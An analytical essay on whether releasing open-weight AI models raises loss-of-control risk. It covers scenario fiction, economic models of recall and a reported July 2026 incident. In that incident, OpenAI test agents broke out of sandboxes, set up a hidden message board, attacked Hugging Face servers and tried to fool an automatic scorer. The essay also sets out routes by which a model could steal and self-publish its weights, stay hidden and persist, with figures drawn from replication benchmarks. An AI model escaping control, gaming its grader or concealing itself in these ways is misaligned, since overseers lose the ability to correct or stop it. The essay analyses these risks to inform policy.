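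| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | DeepMind | It escapes | No | Loss of control | Attempted |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Nobody, once it escapes | It escapes | No | Loss of control | Fails |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Nobody, once the agents leak | They leak | Unclear | Limited loss of control | None described |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Decentralised mayhem" | Anyone | The developer publishes it | Yes | Misuse | Developer can only warn |
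| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy" | FrontierAI | It copies itself | No | Loss of control | Succeeds |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Take-off", virus attack | Anyone | The developer publishes it | Yes | Misuse | None |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Loss of control" ending | Several companies and perhaps the public | Companies deploy them widely | Perhaps | Loss of control | None |

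Published weights are clearly essential to the plot in two rows, both about misuse. Both successful recalls involve closed models. None of these stories covers the whole sequence in which a developer publishes a model in good faith, someone discovers it is misaligned, and people try to deal with the copies.

One of the scenarios that the UK Government Office for Science prepared in 2023 is a partial exception. In it, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, and serious harm comes from a mixture of misuse and accidents. An unpredictable model can cause accidents without having aims of its own, though, so the scenario still isn't about latent misalignment.

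The pattern is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because the authors didn't work independently. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for their input, and the two sets of stories share several ideas. In both, for example, misaligned AIs with different goals avoid a fight by designing a successor that serves them all. Their agreement about where loss of control starts may partly reflect the same few people's views.

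### The complaint that open models are missing

Some readers have complained that the best-known scenarios ignore open models. They say that *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" only once and never mentions open models, and that *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* mentions neither. They are right that *AI 2027* uses "open source" once, in the slowdown ending, where activists talk about universal basic income and open source. But they are wrong that it never mentions open models, since it describes an open-weight model that matches Agent-0 in early 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade, mentions open models several times but argues that they will soon fall too far behind to matter.

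One fair criticism of AI 2027 is that it doesn't explain what happens to open models. Governments might have banned them, companies might have stopped releasing them, or people might still be using them without much effect. The world would look different in each case. In the scenario, OpenBrain asks its model Safer-3 in February 2028 for the most dangerous thing it could do. Safer-3 offers plans for "mirror life", an organism built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models stayed a year behind, anyone could get similar plans in early 2029, when people in the scenario are enjoying new cures and flying cars.

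The complaint also covers loss of control. A company that fears its own model can at least restrict it. Once a published model is equally capable, some people will run it without safeguards, and a few will deliberately let it act on its own. Slowing the leading companies could make this worse if it delays the powerful AI that might defend against such models. Kokotajlo has replied that a model a year out of date would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself.

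### Why authors leave open models out

Kokotajlo has also said that the authors had little space. This can't be the main reason, because *AI 2027* has 23 appendices, including one on how fast each server could send its share of the stolen weights without attracting attention. The authors had room for open models but didn't consider them very important.

A bigger reason released weights matter little in *AI 2027* is that the scenario assumes very fast progress. By September 2027, copies of the AI system Agent-4 make a year's worth of improvements in AI methods every week, so even a recent open model is far out of date. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a companion essay on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, discusses the "(ir)relevance" of open-source AI and puts the leading companies a year or two ahead of it. The essay also predicts that companies will release few new models during an intelligence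 explosion because they would rather spend the resources on going faster.

But open models can still play a role when progress is fast. AI also improves itself in "Take-off", but UnboundAI still releases superintelligent models with open weights because it fears that American companies will dominate. The two scenarios differ in what companies choose to publish. So far the Centre for Future Generations has the better guess, since companies still publish models as capable as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. We don't know whether they will publish much more dangerous models, and even OmniAI hesitates in "Decentralised mayhem".

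Kokotajlo's background and subject also help explain why his scenario is set inside an AI company. He used to work at OpenAI, and the scenario is mainly about what happens when AI takes over AI research, which needs enormous amounts of computing power that only a few companies have. A story about many people running weaker models on ordinary machines would need different characters and would probably end in a different kind of disaster.

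It is also easier to write about one villain than about thousands. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat all the copies of Agent-4 as a single character because, they say, the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation. Holders of a published model would soon make their copies less alike by patching or fine-tuning them. An author could reasonably choose another plot to avoid following all of these people at once, but the difficulty of writing this one is not evidence that it is unlikely.

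## How would a released model slip out of human control?

The Rogue Replication Timeline, the blogger Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, does begin with an open release. Somebody publishes a capable model in mid-2026, and within months many thousands of copies are running with nobody in charge of them. Ånestrand calls these copies "rogue AIs", which he defines as AI systems that replicate themselves and operate without human oversight. A rogue AI can be completely obedient under this definition, as most of those in his scenario are.

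### A wave that starts with a release

The timeline follows *AI 2027* until the middle of 2026. By then, an AI that can copy itself from server to server exists, but the wave of self-copying AIs starts about six months after that AI was developed, when a sufficiently capable model becomes open source. Some people deploy the model with too few safeguards. Others deliberately send copies out on missions, usually with some cryptocurrency to pay for the first servers. The number of copies grows exponentially for a few months before governments organise a response.

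By November 2026 about 100,000 instances (running copies) are active. Ånestrand divides them by aim:

| Aim | Share | Approximate number | Where the aim mostly comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People and companies who collect the profits |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Governments |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Instructions such as "help as many people as possible" |
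| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Curious or malicious people, jailbreaks, faulty fine-tuning |

Moneymaking AIs dominate because they tend to start with more funds and spend most of their income on more computing power. Governments and AI companies target the destructive AIs first, which keeps that group small. The group never disappears, partly because AIs from the other groups become destructive. The destructive AIs attack power grids and water treatment plants but usually fail, since they are only about as good at hacking as human professionals.

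The second stage involves a closed model. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, as in *AI 2027*, and the US government responds by letting Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks on its own. Some instances rent servers from cloud companies. Someone at one of those companies realises that Agent-2 is running there, copies the weights and sells access to them on the dark web. Other people persuade instances of Agent-2 to hand over the weights. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the older rogue AIs. The rogue AI population reaches about a million by around April, having doubled every six or seven weeks since November.

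In this story, a published model starts the wave, but a leaked one, Agent-2, later takes it over. OpenBrain had kept Agent-2 closed, but that no longer protected anyone once the government deployed it on other people's machines.

### Why governments can't remove them all

In the timeline, governments could eliminate the rogue AIs only by shutting down most of the world's data centres, which would cost far too much, so they start building systems to monitor computing power instead. After Agent-2 spreads, many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and they require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies resist because rogue AIs are good customers, and a few countries welcome the extra labour the AIs provide. Agent-2 can get past most identity checks by hacking, using stolen identities, or paying or deceiving people who can pass them.

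Identifying the processors that run rogue copies seems to me a harder problem than the number of copies. Each instance of gpt-oss-120b needs one processor, so 100,000 instances would take up far fewer processors than the world's data centres contain. In a reply to a reader, Ånestrand suggested that Agent-2 is too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million. But thousands of ordinary customers run any popular open model, and from outside a rogue copy may look just like theirs. A stolen model stands out more, because only its developer should be running it.

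### Most of these AIs are following orders

The timeline mainly follows route 4, in which a person lets a model operate without oversight. Most of the moneymaking AIs send their profits to whoever deployed them, and the cyberwarfare AIs start with government resources. Ånestrand still counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore, not even the people whose instructions they follow.

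Latent misalignment plays almost no part in this. The closest case is a small number of AIs that fine-tune themselves to get around their ethical limits and accidentally acquire harmful tendencies. This is route 3, except that the model does the fine-tuning itself.

The developer's inability to recall the model matters a great deal even if the model has no hidden aims. If the model had been closed, the developer could have closed the accounts of people who sent copies out, without having to find a fault in the model, which may not have had one. A model that is neither misaligned nor easy for terrorists to fine-tune might still obey somebody who told it to earn money and keep itself running. That risk would remain even if OpenBrain asked Agent-2 to check a newly released model for both problems, which one reader suggested would be enough to show that the model was harmless.

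The most dangerous AI in the timeline is again closed. Ånestrand planned for Agent-4 to escape in October 2027, after it discovers that OpenBrain intends to replace it with a safer model. By then the weaker rogue AIs have caused so many crises that governments are used to cooperating against them, and the United States and China work together earlier and more sincerely than in *AI 2027*. The story ends with two political blocs sharing power under superintelligent AIs bound by a treaty. The open release does some good in this story because it gives the world a warning while the escaped AIs are still weak. But the story conveniently assumes that the first wave is bad enough to frighten governments without doing lasting damage.

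### What a rogue AI needs besides weights

People were studying this kind of replication well before the timeline. In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term covers an AI agent's ability to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new problems. At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 countries included this ability among those that could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to an analysis by METR (2024) of how rogue replicating agents might emerge and cause harm.

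A rogue AI needs its weights, computing power to run them, and money to keep paying for that power. It also needs to stay hidden, at least from anyone who would switch it off, and to keep running after people find and remove some of its copies.

Publishing a model directly supplies only the weights. It also makes concealment somewhat easier, for the reason above, and persistence much easier, because anyone who still has the file can start the model again. An escaped model would still need computing power and money. Sean Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs perhaps 20 or 30 of Nvidia's B300 processors. Few data centres could host it, and the owner would notice an escaped copy using millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A laptop-sized model like gpt-oss-20b would be much easier to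 hide but is also much less capable, and a rogue AI would have to be both small enough to escape attention and capable enough to support itself.

Human help makes this much easier. Somebody who downloads a model and sends it out can rent the first servers in their own name, pay the first bills and restart it if it crashes. The model then needs far less ability than one that has to escape and survive alone. This is a good reason to expect route 4 before the other routes to loss of control, as happens in Ånestrand's story.

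### The closed route: OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A closed model first has to escape its developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities.

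Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

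*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and copying four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

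In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but it didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face by 13 July. A separate break-in to OpenAI's own research systems set off the company's alarm on 19 July, and it connected its models to the Hugging Face attack the next day. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the incident responders did not understand how important this was.

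None of the published accounts reports that any weights left OpenAI. The thefts described in OpenAI's technical report involved code, data and credentials, and the models that issued the commands seem to have stayed on the company's own machines. Wijk and colleagues did not independently confirm this, because the extent of the security breach was outside the scope of their investigation, but it fits with how the incident ended. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down everything that used the research model's family and locked away the weights, except for one little-used version that it missed, then found and shut down on 29 July. A company that needed almost another week to find one more version on its own servers would have no realistic chance of finding every copy of a released model on other people's.

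Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a distinction by Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan*, between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard OpenAI's agents only misbehaved. Alan Woodward, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed, also denied that this was a case of running amok. The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. I would still count it as evidence about loss of control, because hundreds of agents got around technical limits and did things that no human had told them to do. They had the first three links of the chain only because OpenAI was unwittingly supplying them. (Nor was OpenAI the only company with this problem: Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that Anthropic's models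 also escaped internal testing.)

### What if the research model had been open?

Two details of the incident suggest what might happen if a company published a model with the same tendencies.

When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it wiped the message board. Agents had a new one within days. They ran on the research model, whose training had overlapped with the first board's existence. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common during part of that training. The habit probably survived the wipe because it was in the weights, in which case anyone who downloaded such a model would get the habit too.

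OpenAI also tested adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, which reduced the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These safeguards are not part of the weights. A company could therefore see very little misbehaviour in its own product, publish the model in good faith, and leave each new user to decide whether to keep the safeguards.

This is the best real support so far, though indirect, for worrying about latent misalignment in released models. The research model stayed closed, and its agents were pursuing a test score, a much narrower aim than power or survival. The behaviour also appeared under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, a lot of computing time and many copies running at once. But people who download a model can create unusual conditions too, and OpenAI expected in August that open-source models would soon have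 comparable abilities.

Congress's response addressed only closed models, whose weights have not been released. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) publicised Lieu's bill to require a shutdown ability. OpenAI could have met that requirement in July if it had noticed the incident in time.

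### A model that publishes itself

In Goedecke's story, an escaping model gets around the hardware problem by getting other people to run it willingly. A closed model obtains its own weights, uploads them under the name of an invented company and announces a new open-weight release. Hosting companies rush to offer it, as they do with any strong open model, and users connect it to their software. The hosting companies and users supply the computing power and the money. The model can operate openly as long as it conceals where it came from.

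Its real developer would probably soon recognise the model from its technical details, but by then it would be too late to get the copies back. Goedecke expects that if the United States banned companies from hosting the model, somebody in another country would host it. This is plausible, given that OctoAI kept hosting WizardLM-2, though hosts might take a warning that a model had stolen itself more seriously than a missed toxicity test.

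Goedecke himself says the hardest step is getting hold of the weights, because they are very large and companies guard them closely. In the July incident, agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face and posted other stolen data on public pages there. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are about 90 times as large as that file, and the best closed models are presumably larger still. Moving that much data without setting off an alarm would be harder, although OpenAI's alarms in July were not very good.

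It is also unclear how much the model would achieve by escaping this way. The new copies wouldn't remember the escape, and they might not share a goal or coordinate with one another. Users would give them coding tasks and fine-tune them for other purposes. Goedecke argues that this still counts as an escape, because the copies would tend to think like the original and would have time to reflect while they worked. I think he is right that the developer would lose control. Whether everyone else would too depends on what the copies do later, and copies with no lasting aims might simply be useful coding assistants.

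In an ordinary release, a developer that unknowingly publishes a misaligned model completes all the steps in Goedecke's story for the model. It doesn't need to break into anything or invent a company, and a real developer has told its users that it is safe.

| Link | Published model that a person sends out | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Goedecke's self-publishing model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
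| Weights | Anyone can download them | Apparently stayed at OpenAI | The model must copy them out |
| Computing power | The sender's at first, then rented | OpenAI's, plus machines they broke into | Hosting companies' |
| Money | The sender's at first, then its own earnings | OpenAI paid | Users pay |
| Concealment | It resembles ordinary use of the same model | It failed within two weeks | It hides only its origin |
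| Persistence | Anyone with the file can restart it | It ended when OpenAI shut the models down | Anyone with the file can restart it |

### How well can models replicate on their own?

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up new copies and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each group, it reached that level in nine. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out from behind simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

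Those results are now old, and the tests gave models ten tries at isolated steps. A rogue AI would have to complete all the steps in order, and a failed attempt could expose it. But the agents of July 2026 shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could make up for hundreds of failures by others.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the related question of whether AI agents inside a company could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It studied the best internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have avoided detection indefinitely. Two months after the report was published, OpenAI's agents did roughly what it had described.

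Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, as predicting that within six months the best agents will probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thinks this could lead to a takeover. The agents would not have to copy any weights out, because the company would already be providing and paying for the computing power. They would only have to stay hidden and keep running, and publication makes both easier for a model outside the company. So as agents get better at hiding from a watchful developer, the danger inside companies gets closer, while a published model's main obstacle is still paying for enough hardware.

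### The timeline's 2026 and the real one

The first dates in Ånestrand's forecast have passed. He expected an AI able to go rogue in early 2026, a wave of rogue AIs from the middle of the year and about 100,000 of them by November. By December 2026, nobody had publicly documented anything like this. A few self-sustaining copies of open models might exist without anyone knowing, but 20,000 AIs engaged in cyberwarfare and another 3,000 attacking infrastructure would be hard to miss. OpenAI's technical report described the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and those agents came from a closed model.

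The first date looks fairly accurate if "able to go rogue" means able to start going rogue. METR found about that level of ability in closed models in February and March. The wave may not have appeared partly because open models were not yet good enough at surviving on their own.

But the timeline's rogue AIs get a lot of human help, so ability may not be the whole explanation. I suspect Ånestrand overestimated how many people would want to set one loose. Somebody who wants an AI to earn money can run it as an ordinary agent, collect the profits and switch it off when it starts losing money or breaking the law, so they gain little by giving up control. A rogue copy also has to compete with everyone else who downloaded the same model, most of whom can rent servers without faking an identity. Criminals and governments have a better reason to cut their ties to an agent, because that makes it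 harder to trace back to them. Cyberwarfare and crime might therefore make up much more than about 20% of a first wave.

A forecast made in 2025 would not be far off if it were too early by some months. The number of willing senders could grow as open models get better at supporting themselves.

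## When does the ability to recall a model have value?

A developer that keeps a model closed can switch it off later. This ability has value only if the developer might learn that the model is dangerous while there is still time to act. Economists studying wilderness worked out a general version of this point in the 1970s.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that people can either preserve or develop permanently, without knowing how much they will later value it in its natural state. Preservation has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because people can still develop the land later if they turn out not to care about preserving it. Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.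 It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is hazardous. Publishing the weights will bring a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 30 if it isn't. The expected value of publishing today is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than the 0 from never publishing. Now suppose the company could find out for certain by waiting a year, although the benefit of a safe release would fall to 8 because the model would be older. It would then publish only if the model was safe, so the expected value of waiting would be 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is better than publishing today. But if the company learned nothing during the year, the expected value of publishing at the end of it would be 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.4, and it should have published at once.

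### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is only partly true of AI, since OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery only after the public began using the model. A developer can learn from real use and still withdraw the model if the release was closed, but not if it was open.

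Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, analyses this difference with a model of AI adoption over two periods. Harm can come to light only through use, and wider use in the first period makes it more likely that people notice. Suppose that a harmful technology does four times as much damage as it brings benefit, and that society values the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, it should adopt the technology if the chance of harm is below 25%. If it can learn from the first period and reverse its decision, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. If it can't reverse the decision, full adoption is best only up to about 15%. (The 39% follows from the payoffs in Gans's draft. The threshold printed there has a sign error and would give 61%.)

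When the chance of harm is exactly 25% and adoption is irreversible, the best policy in this example is to adopt the technology halfway, which limits the damage while still giving people a fair chance of noticing the harm. A developer can do something similar with a closed model by limiting how many customers can use it. It can't publish weights halfway, but it can publish a smaller model first.

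In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), people learn about a new technology's dangers only as time passes. Each sector of the economy can adopt the technology, but if a disaster happens, a sector already using it may be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of getting stuck and the lasting damage. If every sector could always switch back, that expected loss would be zero. The paper concludes that adoption should be gradual, and usually slower for a technology that improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage if people get stuck with it.

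Their example of getting stuck is schools that can't give up chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning. A company could switch off a closed chatbot in that situation, but it might face protests like those OpenAI faced over GPT-4o, so closed models are not perfectly reversible either.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning and recommends a cap on how fast a technology may grow, which regulators adjust as they learn more. A regulator could cap the use of a closed model much more easily than the use of a file that people are already copying, because the closed model's developer controls its servers. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), treats research itself as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it. On that view, keeping a model's weights closed preserves only part of the option to reverse course,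 because the developer may already have published the methods behind the model.

### A rough formula for irrevocability

None of these models was designed for a file that anyone can copy. A simpler calculation shows what would have to be true for irrevocability to matter more in one kind of case than in another:

Extra expected harm from irrevocability = p(1 − d) × h × r × (H − T)

- p is the chance that the model has a particular hazard.
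- d is the chance that tests catch the hazard before release and the developer deals with it.
- h is the harm the hazard does each month while the model is in full use.
- r is the share of use that survives when the developer withdraws the model.
- T is the month in which people discover the hazard.
- H is the month in which the model would have fallen out of use anyway.

Until month T, an open model and a closed one do the same harm. The developer of the closed model then switches it off, while a share r of the open model's use continues until month H. The formula counts only the harm from that continued use.

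Suppose a model would otherwise be used for 36 months, but people discover a hazard after 6 months and the developer withdraws it. A closed model does 6 months of harm. If the model is open and 80% of its use continues after withdrawal, it does the equivalent of 24 more months of harm (0.8 × 30), for a total of 30 months, or five times as much.

Now compare two hazards. There is a 30% chance that malicious people could use the model to do serious damage, and tests catch this 90% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the model has latent misalignment, and tests catch this only 30% of the time. If both do the same harm per month, irrevocability adds:

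- 0.3 × 0.1 × 24h = 0.72h for misuse
- 0.1 × 0.7 × 24h = 1.68h for latent misalignment

Being unable to recall a model does more than twice as much harm through misalignment as through misuse, even though misalignment is only a third as likely. A recall is needed only for dangers the developer didn't find before release, and tests miss 70% of misalignment but only 10% of misuse hazards.

These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a different answer. The table shows how much each invented number would have to change, with the rest held fixed, to make the two results equal.

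| Input | Value in the example | Value that gives a tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly harm from misalignment, compared with misuse | 100% | 43% |
| Chance of latent misalignment | 10% | 4.3% |
| Chance of a misuse hazard | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that tests catch misalignment | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that tests catch a misuse hazard | 90% | 77% |
| Share of the misaligned model's use that survives | 80% | 34% |
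| Month in which people discover the misalignment | 6 | 23 |

The result is most sensitive to how well tests catch misuse. A drop from 90% to 77% more than doubles the share of hazards that get through, from 10% to 23%. The relative harm per month also matters a lot, and it is probably the hardest input to estimate. A misaligned model that gives slightly worse advice does far less than 43% of the harm of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but one that breaks into other companies' servers might do more than 43%.

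The same share of use probably wouldn't survive in both cases, either. Somebody who uses a model for crime will keep it after the developer asks everyone to delete it. People who use a misaligned model to write software would generally prefer one that works properly, so most might switch if they heard about the problem. The slow replacement of models in open-source projects suggests that many wouldn't get round to it, but a surviving share of 34% isn't absurd.

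The formula also assumes that the developer of a closed model withdraws it as soon as anyone discovers the hazard. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite serious evidence against it. If developers always withdrew their closed models after discovering a misuse hazard, but only 43% of the time after discovering misalignment, the two results would again be equal. This could easily happen, since evidence of misalignment may be ambiguous and a company has a lot to lose by switching off its best model.

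Publishing a model could reduce harm by helping outsiders discover a hazard sooner, but in this example the published model would still do far more harm than the closed one. Even if outsiders found the fault on the day of release, 80% of the use would continue for 36 months and do 28.8 months' worth of harm, compared with 6 for the closed model. Early discovery would help much more if most users then switched, or if the developers of other models could use what the outsiders had learned.

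### What if another model can do the same thing?

Harm counts in the formula only if it would not have happened without the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the related point that restricting access delays only people who can't get a similar ability another way. A well-funded attacker might steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small organisation trying to defend itself might have no alternative. Restricting access could then delay defenders more than attackers.

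Switching off Fable 5 did little to prevent misuse if Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit demonstration. But recalling a misaligned model could help even if equally capable models remain available, because they may not have the same fault. People would switch to one of those models, and the harm would stop. This is a reason to expect recall to matter more for misalignment than for misuse, unless developers train their models so similarly that they all have the fault.

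Commey also models irrevocability explicitly, as a one-time penalty for publishing weights. The model compares four policies: closed access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. In the main example, the penalty is 0.38 for publishing with safeguards, 0.52 for publishing with minimal safeguards, and zero for closed access. The units are arbitrary, and Commey chose the numbers for illustration.

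Early access for defenders scores best in that example, at −1.07 with a head start of 1.72 years. Immediate publication with safeguards is close behind at −1.11, while closed access scores −1.46. The penalty for irrevocability determines which of the first two ranks higher. Without it, immediate publication with safeguards would lead with about −0.73, against about −0.86 for early access with the same head start. But the penalty would have to nearly double, to about 0.73, before permanently closed access beat immediate publication with safeguards.

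This fixed cost doesn't depend on when people discover a problem or how many copies are still in use, so it can't show whether recall is more valuable for a hazard that people notice after a month or after two years. Commey suggests that future work link rare disasters to the continued availability of weights.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also favours early access for defenders. It models a contest in which attackers look for software flaws to exploit while defenders try to fix them. Defenders have more to do, because after finding a flaw they have to write, test and ship a patch, then wait for people to install it. Giving both sides the same new model at the same time doesn't remove the attackers' advantage, but giving it to defenders first can. The paper mentions that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the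 Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Early access uses the time before an irreversible step to reduce the harm that might follow, but a long delay alone isn't enough. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years to put their protections in place, while attackers need an average of three months to get a similar model elsewhere. Even with a one-year head start, the defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing before either the attackers succeed or the model is publicly released.

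In the game that Landolt and colleagues analyse, the developer commits to a release policy at the start and cannot recall the model later. Both studies are about people who use AI to attack other people. Neither includes an AI with aims of its own, so we can't tell from them how misuse and latent misalignment would compare.

The ability to recall a model can also cause harm. Commey accounts for failures of closed systems, such as political interference or an attack on the provider. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, closed access was the best policy in about 26% of cases when the harm from such failures was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in about 13% when it was in the highest quarter. The US government seems to want recall for some purposes and not for others. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, but a national-security memorandum from the same month requires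 agencies to make sure that vendors can't disable AI systems used in the agencies' missions.

Hugging Face had a similar problem while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the material contained real exploits. Its staff needed a model that no provider could block, so they finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

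### When the warning comes too late

The formula assumes that harm builds up month by month. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might instead behave well until it could take control. The first clear sign of misalignment would then be the takeover itself, and by then people couldn't switch off even a closed model. This is roughly what happens in the Centre for Future Generations' "Loss of control" ending.

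In this case irrevocability adds very little expected harm, even though the harm itself is enormous, because recall could prevent it only if someone discovered the misalignment before the catastrophe. A person can therefore consistently believe that misalignment is the greatest danger from AI and that the ability to recall a model would hardly reduce that danger.

Recall is most valuable when a warning comes after release but before the catastrophe. Two weeks' notice might be enough for a closed model, if its developer is willing to act and the model doesn't resist. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, and OpenAI shut down every version of its research model in nine days. The same notice about an open model would give its developer time to publish a warning, but most copies would probably still be running at the end of the two weeks.

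A misaligned AI might act before victory is certain, either because it misjudges its chances or because it has a limited aim that it can pursue immediately, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Misalignment might also be harder to hide in an open model. Thousands of people would run the model in different conditions and fine-tune it for different purposes, and the copies would have no easy way to coordinate when to act. One copy that acted too soon could expose the rest. If so, open models would give people more warnings than closed ones, but people would be less able to act on those warnings because they couldn't recall the weights.

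The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after about four months because it had newer models. If a misaligned model were waiting for an opportunity to act, routine retirement might remove it before one came, unless it had already passed its aims on to its successor. Old copies of an open model could keep waiting for as long as somebody ran them.

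### Dangers that appear after release

The calculation so far has assumed that any misuse hazard is present at release, so good tests can find it. But people keep finding ways to get more capability out of existing weights, through fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. AI researchers call this elicitation. A model could pass an honest and thorough test and become dangerous a year later without its developer changing anything.

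Nesov (2024) described this problem in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Open models such as Meta's Llama-3-405B couldn't do this and seemed fairly harmless. Nesov worried that Meta would publish a larger model before outsiders knew how to add this ability. Evaluators would test the model without it and find nothing alarming. A few months later, the method might be cheap and public, and the model could exceed limits it had been within when Meta decided to publish it.

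Something like this happened to Llama-3-405B. Meta published it in July 2024, when nobody outside the leading companies had a practical way to train it to reason at length. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a set of only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which made this kind of fine-tuning very cheap. In *Cogito v2 Preview*, Deep Cogito later announced a 405-billion-parameter version that can reason before answering, and described its Llama-based models as a "significant upgrade" over the originals. The developer of a closed model could have retested it when the new method appeared and restricted it if necessary, but Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama-3-405B that people already had.

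Later elicitation can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose that only half of the misuse hazards exist at release, and tests still catch 90% of those. The other half appear in month 18, when someone invents a new method, and people recognise the danger six months later. No test at release could have caught these, but the model has only 12 months of use left. Irrevocability now adds:

- 0.15 × 0.1 × 24h = 0.36h for the hazards present at release
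- 0.15 × 0.8 × 12h = 1.44h for the ones that appear later

The total for misuse is 1.80h, slightly more than the 1.68h for latent misalignment. The comparison is not entirely fair, because elicitation could also make a misaligned model more dangerous by giving it abilities it lacked at release. But it shows that being able to find misuse hazards in advance through testing is less of an advantage than it seems.

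Some people conclude that governments should decide which models developers may publish based on the computing power used to train them, rather than on what the models can do at release. Training compute doesn't change when someone invents a new fine-tuning method. But it is a crude measure, and a cautiously low limit could cover models that are already public, such as Llama-3-405B.

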